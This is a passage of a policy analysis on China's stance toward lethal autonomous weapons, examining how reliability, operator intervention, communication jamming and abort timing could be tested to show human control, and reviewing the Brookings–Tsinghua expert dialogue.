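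It takes a surprising amount of testing to show that a country has followed the clause on continuing to improve reliability. To show that a new drone is more reliable than the old one, testers have to measure both and be sure that the difference isn't luck. If the old version is 98 per cent reliable and the new one 99, by a standard calculation they would need about 2,300 flights of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. It usually takes far fewer flights to show that the new version meets a fixed minimum, so the clause would have been easier to verify if China had specified one.

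In 2022 China asked for more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution. The papers on rating drones could help with autonomy, though negotiators would have to add an upper limit to the ratings. The technical papers offer less on evolution. Guo and colleagues' method may help a system cope with uncertainty as it operates, but China's definition of evolution depends on what people expected of the weapon, which a measure of uncertainty doesn't include.

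Evidence of reliability does little to show whether a weapon complies with the law of war, which is one of China's conditions for an acceptable weapon. Wang Zhi defines an operational trial as a measure of effectiveness and suitability for the mission, so testers would need a separate series of trials to measure how often the weapon attacks civilian radars. Lawyers and commanders would then have to decide whether that error rate is acceptable, which depends on what is near the radars.

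Human control is even less related to what these methods measure. A drone that completes its task on each of 299 flights may have no abort command, and greater reliability may even tempt an operator to stop watching. Engineers have to test separately whether people can stop the drone.

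## Chinese writing on human control and the power to stop a weapon

China's diplomats want autonomous weapons to be "always under human control", and in 2022 they added that people must be able to suspend acceptable ones at any time. Chinese engineers also study how operators intervene in unmanned systems. Several of them measure how much help a machine needs or how well it works without help. These measurements don't show whether a person can stop the machine.

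### Measuring intervention

Researchers who rate a drone's autonomy need to know how much its operator helped. *Evaluation of Information Usefulness in Human-Computer Interaction Based on Information Template Libraries* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews how others have measured this. One team looked at how long the operator was in control, how many machines they controlled, and their skill and workload. Another recorded the type, number, depth and time of interventions. A third used four grades, from "a lot" to "almost none", without defining them. Chen and four co-authors, most of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, object that such measures focus on time and frequency and ignore what the operator tells the machine.

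The proposed remedy is a library of standard messages, each scored from 10 to 100 for usefulness. Telling the drone the shape of an obstacle scores 10, telling it that the third target on its strike list is wrong scores 50, and controlling it at least half the time scores 100. Operators must choose the lowest-scoring message that gets the task done, so a drone that needs only low-scoring messages presumably counts as more autonomous.

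The researchers tried the method in one simulation, in which a drone had nine minutes to find billboards in a city with 197 buildings and 598 trees. After four minutes the operator told the drone that the target was red and 300 metres due north, an intervention that scored 30. At seven minutes the operator told it that its third result was wrong, which scored 50, and from the eighth minute helped to steer it for one minute, which scored 90. The trial shows that evaluators can apply the scores, but the researchers acknowledge that further work is needed to establish whether the scores are the right ones.

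To keep the focus on the machine, Chen and colleagues did not test the operator. They assumed a smooth, real-time link and an "all-capable" operator whose help always comes at the right moment, and they compared this person to an adult helping a child find a toy. These assumptions are reasonable for rating a machine, because a clumsy operator could make a good drone look bad. But they exclude delay, jamming and human error, the main reasons people might fail to stop a weapon.

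None of the library's 20 sample messages is an order to stop, and three of the six sample steering commands end with an attack on the target. An operator who takes over the controls could presumably break off the attack. The researchers also expect users to add messages to the library, but a halt order would have to be scored differently, because usefulness here means help in completing the task, and an order to abandon the task doesn't help complete it.

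### Broken links

The 2025 CICC standard for testing groups of unmanned systems requires tests to cover communication delays from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds, the loss of satellite signals and the failure of individual machines. Testers start with simulations, then connect real hardware to a simulation, and finally use real machines outdoors, where they jam chosen radio bands and record whether the machines stay stable and keep operating.

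Testers log how the machines respond to commands, but none of the standard's performance measures covers the operator, a takeover or an abort. One measure could work against human control if an army applied it to weapons. After introducing a fault, such as a degraded radio link, testers record whether each machine completed its task, completed part of it or failed, then calculate the share that remained effective. A radar-hunting drone that lost its link would count as a success if it attacked anyway and as a failure if it broke off because nobody could supervise it. The standard covers unmanned systems in general, and the measure makes sense for a drone that searches for lost hikers.

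Weapons engineers know that the communication link is a weak point. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition*, list jam-resistant communication among the main technical bottlenecks. They work for a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the company that demonstrated the Atlas swarm.

The Chinese popular press has also described munitions that operators can control after launch. Xinmin Evening News (2025) reports that the Israeli Rotem has a two-way data link, which lets the operator recall it or redirect it to another target in mid-flight. The article calls the older Harpy a "fire and forget" weapon, which searches a programmed area for radar signals and follows them to their source. Whether people can recall a munition is therefore partly a design choice.

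### Experiments with operators

Other Chinese researchers include people in their experiments. In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance, Workload*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied operators whose automation failed with varying frequency and severity. The effects differed with both, and the researchers warned against generalising based only on whether the automation fails. Participants' trust in the automation also helped explain how heavy their workload felt when it failed.

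These researchers, from Beijing Jiaotong University, suggest that designers could increase operators' trust through training and better design. More trust in a weapon is an improvement only if the weapon is reliable enough to justify it. Otherwise it adds to automation bias, which states were asked to address in the expert group's December 2025 draft.

The design of the controls also matters, because an operator who has to open two menus before aborting an attack loses seconds. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing optimal interaction for a cooperative operation interface of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle*, compared key presses with touch gestures, voice commands and a combination of gestures and voice. They gave operators tasks such as checking whether drones had reached an area. An army could use the same kind of experiment to measure how long operators take to abort an attack.

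Engineers in the aircraft industry also want to evaluate people and machines together. In *System Architecture and Evaluation Method of Human-machine Collaboration in Flight Control System*, Che, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat evaluating the benefits of collaboration as a precondition for using AI effectively in flight control. Such benefits do not prove that the person is in control, since a crew may perform better because it leaves more to the machine.

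The number of machines per operator will affect any of these results. Lü, Ran and colleagues (2024) note in a review of how crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together that operators at ground stations still control most drones, and that some drones need two or more operators. In Atlas, by contrast, one person reportedly directs 96 drones.

### Twenty seconds to stop a munition

Suppose a munition flying at 50 metres a second locks on to a vehicle 1,000 metres away. It will hit the vehicle in 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 seconds. Its video takes one second to reach the operator, who needs six seconds to notice a problem, decide and press the abort button. The command takes another second to reach the munition and take effect. In those eight seconds the munition travels 8 × 50 = 400 metres.

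If a school bus pulls up beside the vehicle when the munition is 600 metres away, the abort takes effect at 200 metres, four seconds before impact. If the bus appears when the munition is 350 metres away, the munition hits its target one second before the abort can take effect. The operator cannot stop the attack in response to anything that first appears in the last 400 metres.

Most of the delay comes from the person, so a better radio would have a limited effect. With the shortest delay in the CICC standard, 50 milliseconds in each direction, the total would be 6.1 seconds and the munition would still travel 305 metres. With the longest, two seconds each way, the total would be 10 seconds and the distance 500 metres.

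The delay grows if the operator is responsible for four munitions and watches each video for three seconds in turn. A bus that appears just after the operator has looked away may go unseen for nine seconds. This raises the total delay to 17 seconds, in which the munition covers 850 of its 1,000 metres. Testers would miss this added delay if they gave each operator only one screen.

Even with a perfect radio, nobody can suspend this munition "at any time". An army could truthfully promise something narrower, such as that an operator watching one munition can stop it for any problem visible at least eight seconds before impact. Locking on from 2,000 metres would give the operator more time to notice problems that are already there, but the operator still could not respond in time to a problem that first appears in the last 400 metres.

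#### When the enemy jams the link

Suppose the enemy starts jamming the link in both directions when the munition is 700 metres away, and the bus arrives when the munition is at 600 metres. The operator could have stopped the attack over a clear link, but now cannot see the bus or get an abort command through. The munition then does whatever its engineers programmed it to do when it loses contact.

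| Default behaviour | Likely result for the bus | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | The munition strikes beside it | Nobody can stop the attack |
| Break off and circle | The bus is safe if the munition detects the loss in time | The enemy can protect any target with a jammer |
| Self-destruct in the air | The bus is probably safe | Debris falls on whatever is below |

The munition can detect a lost link only when signals stop arriving. If it waits three seconds before reacting, it flies another 150 metres, so it won't react to jamming that starts in the last 150 metres. With a shorter wait, it might abandon good attacks because of brief interference.

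What a munition does by default when it loses contact can matter more than how reliably it obeys an abort command. Suppose the enemy jams 30 per cent of attacks, and the abort command works 99 per cent of the time on a clear link but never on a jammed one. When a problem appears early enough for the attack to be stopped, a munition that continues by default will stop in 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69 per cent of cases. One that breaks off when it loses contact, and does so correctly 95 per cent of the time, will stop in 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 98 per cent. Testers who tried only the abort command on a clear link would measure 99 per cent for both munitions.

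They should also jam each direction of the link separately. If the enemy blocks only the video, the operator can still send an abort command without seeing the target. If the enemy blocks only the commands, the operator sees the bus, presses the button and may believe the munition has received the order.

When the munition breaks off by itself, no person suspends it, although engineers or commanders chose that behaviour beforehand. A government could call this choice human control. A stricter reader of the 2022 paper could answer that people must be able to suspend the weapon themselves, and that the default only substitutes for this when they can't.

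### Why a timely abort does not show good judgment

In a trial like this, the tester has already decided that a school bus is a reason to stop, so the operator only has to recognise it and press a button. Suppose civilians appear in 10 of 100 trial attacks. An operator who aborts all 100 would prevent every wrong attack and record excellent reaction times without exercising any judgment, so testers also have to count needless aborts.

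Faster reactions can also mean worse judgment. An operator who takes two seconds instead of six cuts the total delay to four seconds and the distance within which the weapon can't be stopped to 200 metres. But two seconds may be too short to tell a bus from a troop carrier in a blurred picture, and an army that rewards quick reactions may train its operators to act without thinking.

Testers can't score some decisions as right or wrong. If a missile launcher is about to fire at a town and two people are walking past it, careful officers may disagree about whether the expected harm from striking the launcher is excessive. A panel of commanders and lawyers could examine the reasons operators give afterwards. This would come closer to testing judgment than timing their decisions does, though the panel might also disagree.

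The video may also lack the most important facts, such as whether the building next to the launcher is a clinic. The commander needs to find that out before launch. If nobody checks a map, even an operator with a perfect abort record could destroy the clinic.

### How practices pull China's position apart

China supports a ban on LAWS but defines them narrowly. Qiao-Franco and Bode explain this tension by looking at what Chinese actors do in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. They argue that competing practices in these areas create different ideas of proper human control and machine autonomy, which pull China's position on LAWS in different directions. As a result, they write, China's understanding of how people and machines should interact contains "many shades of grey".

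The technical papers fit this account quite well. Chen and colleagues want to know how little help a drone needs, and CICC's testers give credit to machines that finish their tasks despite a bad link. These are ordinary engineering aims, but a diplomat who wants weapons to remain under human control might see the results as a warning.

On this view, the gap between China's promises and its tests could have developed without anyone planning it. Kania, however, saw strategic ambiguity in China's position. Both views could be right, because diplomats may find an ambiguity useful even if they did not create it. Qiao-Franco and Bode also hope to help states find common ground on regulation. They study how ideas about human control develop, but they do not propose a way to test that control, and their analysis cannot show how well PLA operators supervise real weapons.

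### Where experts ask for more

Some experts have asked for more than China's official papers do. The Defense Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control Network's 2022 draft *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 principles for military AI, from design to deployment and use. The draft would forbid the use of LAWS and require "meaningful human control", a phrase that Chinese diplomats rejected in 2016 as vague. It doesn't define the phrase either, but it adds that people who work with AI should not suffer "cognitive overload".

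Testers could apply that addition by giving an operator one munition to watch, then two, then four, and recording when the operator starts to fail to notice school buses. The result would help an army decide how many munitions one person may supervise, a question that none of China's main diplomatic papers addresses.

The network also asks for "strict technical and ethical assessments" of military AI systems and a way to trace responsibility. China's ethics paper of November 2022 called for evaluation before use, but it covered AI products in general. The network calls for training users to understand the consequences of using a system, much as the ethics paper does.

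The draft has some of the same gaps as the official papers. It sets no pass mark, names no assessor, and does not define LAWS or require that people be able to stop a weapon. It is unsigned, and the network invited comments and new members, so it is weak evidence of how widely Chinese experts shared these views.

#### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Better evidence comes from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds. The dialogue produced a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the purpose was to agree on definitions and to understand why the two sides' definitions differ.

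In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of a written exchange, Sisson set out a model of how military AI could cause a crisis between states, and three other participants replied. One of them, Sun Chenghao of CISS, made the clearest Chinese demand for evidence of human control. He wrote that the "credibility and authenticity" of such control had to be "demonstrable", not just asserted. He observed that in many systems with a nominal human supervisor, the person only gives formal approval and has little real opportunity to intervene.

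This goes well beyond the official papers, in which China requires human control but does not ask armies to demonstrate it. Sun did not say how armies should demonstrate it. The munition example suggests they could start by recording how often operators stopped wrong attacks, how late they could still stop them, and what happened when the link failed.

Sun was also more specific about the kind of control, distinguishing systems with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. In common usage, a person in the loop must approve an action, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. Sun would require a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese technical review, similarly divides decisions into those led by people, those led by machines and those made by both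 together.

If the enemy jams the link, a munition that needs a person's approval will not attack unless approval has already arrived. One that a person only supervises may continue unless its engineers gave it a safer default. Sun accepts either arrangement, so his rule would still need a test of what the munition does when it loses contact.

Sun would let some reconnaissance and logistics systems run without constant human control, provided that people could verify them and trace their actions. This is stricter than the 2022 working paper, in which China treated reconnaissance drones as no humanitarian concern. But it is hard to separate these systems from those that need closer control, because a reconnaissance drone may identify targets for other weapons, and Sun would then require a person in or on the loop.

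Sun proposes a detailed log of errors that people can explain, sorted by type and effect. He also wants regular reports on errors they can't explain, including "uncontrolled self-learning". These would cover cases where a system's decisions differ greatly from what people expected, such as when a drone misidentifies a target. The reports would help evaluators apply the "evolution" criterion in China's definition of LAWS, as long as someone recorded those expectations before each trial.

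Colin Kahl, an American participant, suggested that the two countries exchange their principles for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, along with documents about the process but no computer code. He also proposed that both militaries require a person to explicitly approve any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as aircraft intercepts. Under that rule, jamming a weapon's communications would prevent an attack rather than stop a person from cancelling one. Kahl acknowledged a serious obstacle, since the openness needed to build confidence might expose weaknesses or help spies.

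Xiao (2025), the deputy director of CISS, put more weight on trust between the two governments. She argued that each side's efforts to protect itself were making the other feel less secure. She wanted them to identify areas too sensitive for cooperation, and to exchange safety principles and good practice in other areas. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, she supported joint discussions on "AI evaluation and safety testing" but did not say whether the discussions should cover weapons.

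Qi Haotian, another contributor to that collection, warns that human control at the strategic level involves more than who holds "the button", because AI is embedded at many points where people and machines work together. The munition has the same problem on a smaller scale. If software decides which of four videos the operator sees first, it affects which attacks the operator can stop. Testing only the abort button would not reveal this.

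Qi also compares US and Chinese rules. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. He calls China's approach similar but "somewhat more explicitly regulatory". However, his main Chinese examples are diplomatic proposals, which don't require any PLA official to review weapons.

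Sun is more cautious in the 2026 collection than in his earlier reply. On military matters, he advises the two countries to deepen the principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. His advice may be realistic, since the PLA had twice refused to discuss AI risks with the Pentagon, but it would delay any official exchange on how either military demonstrates human control.
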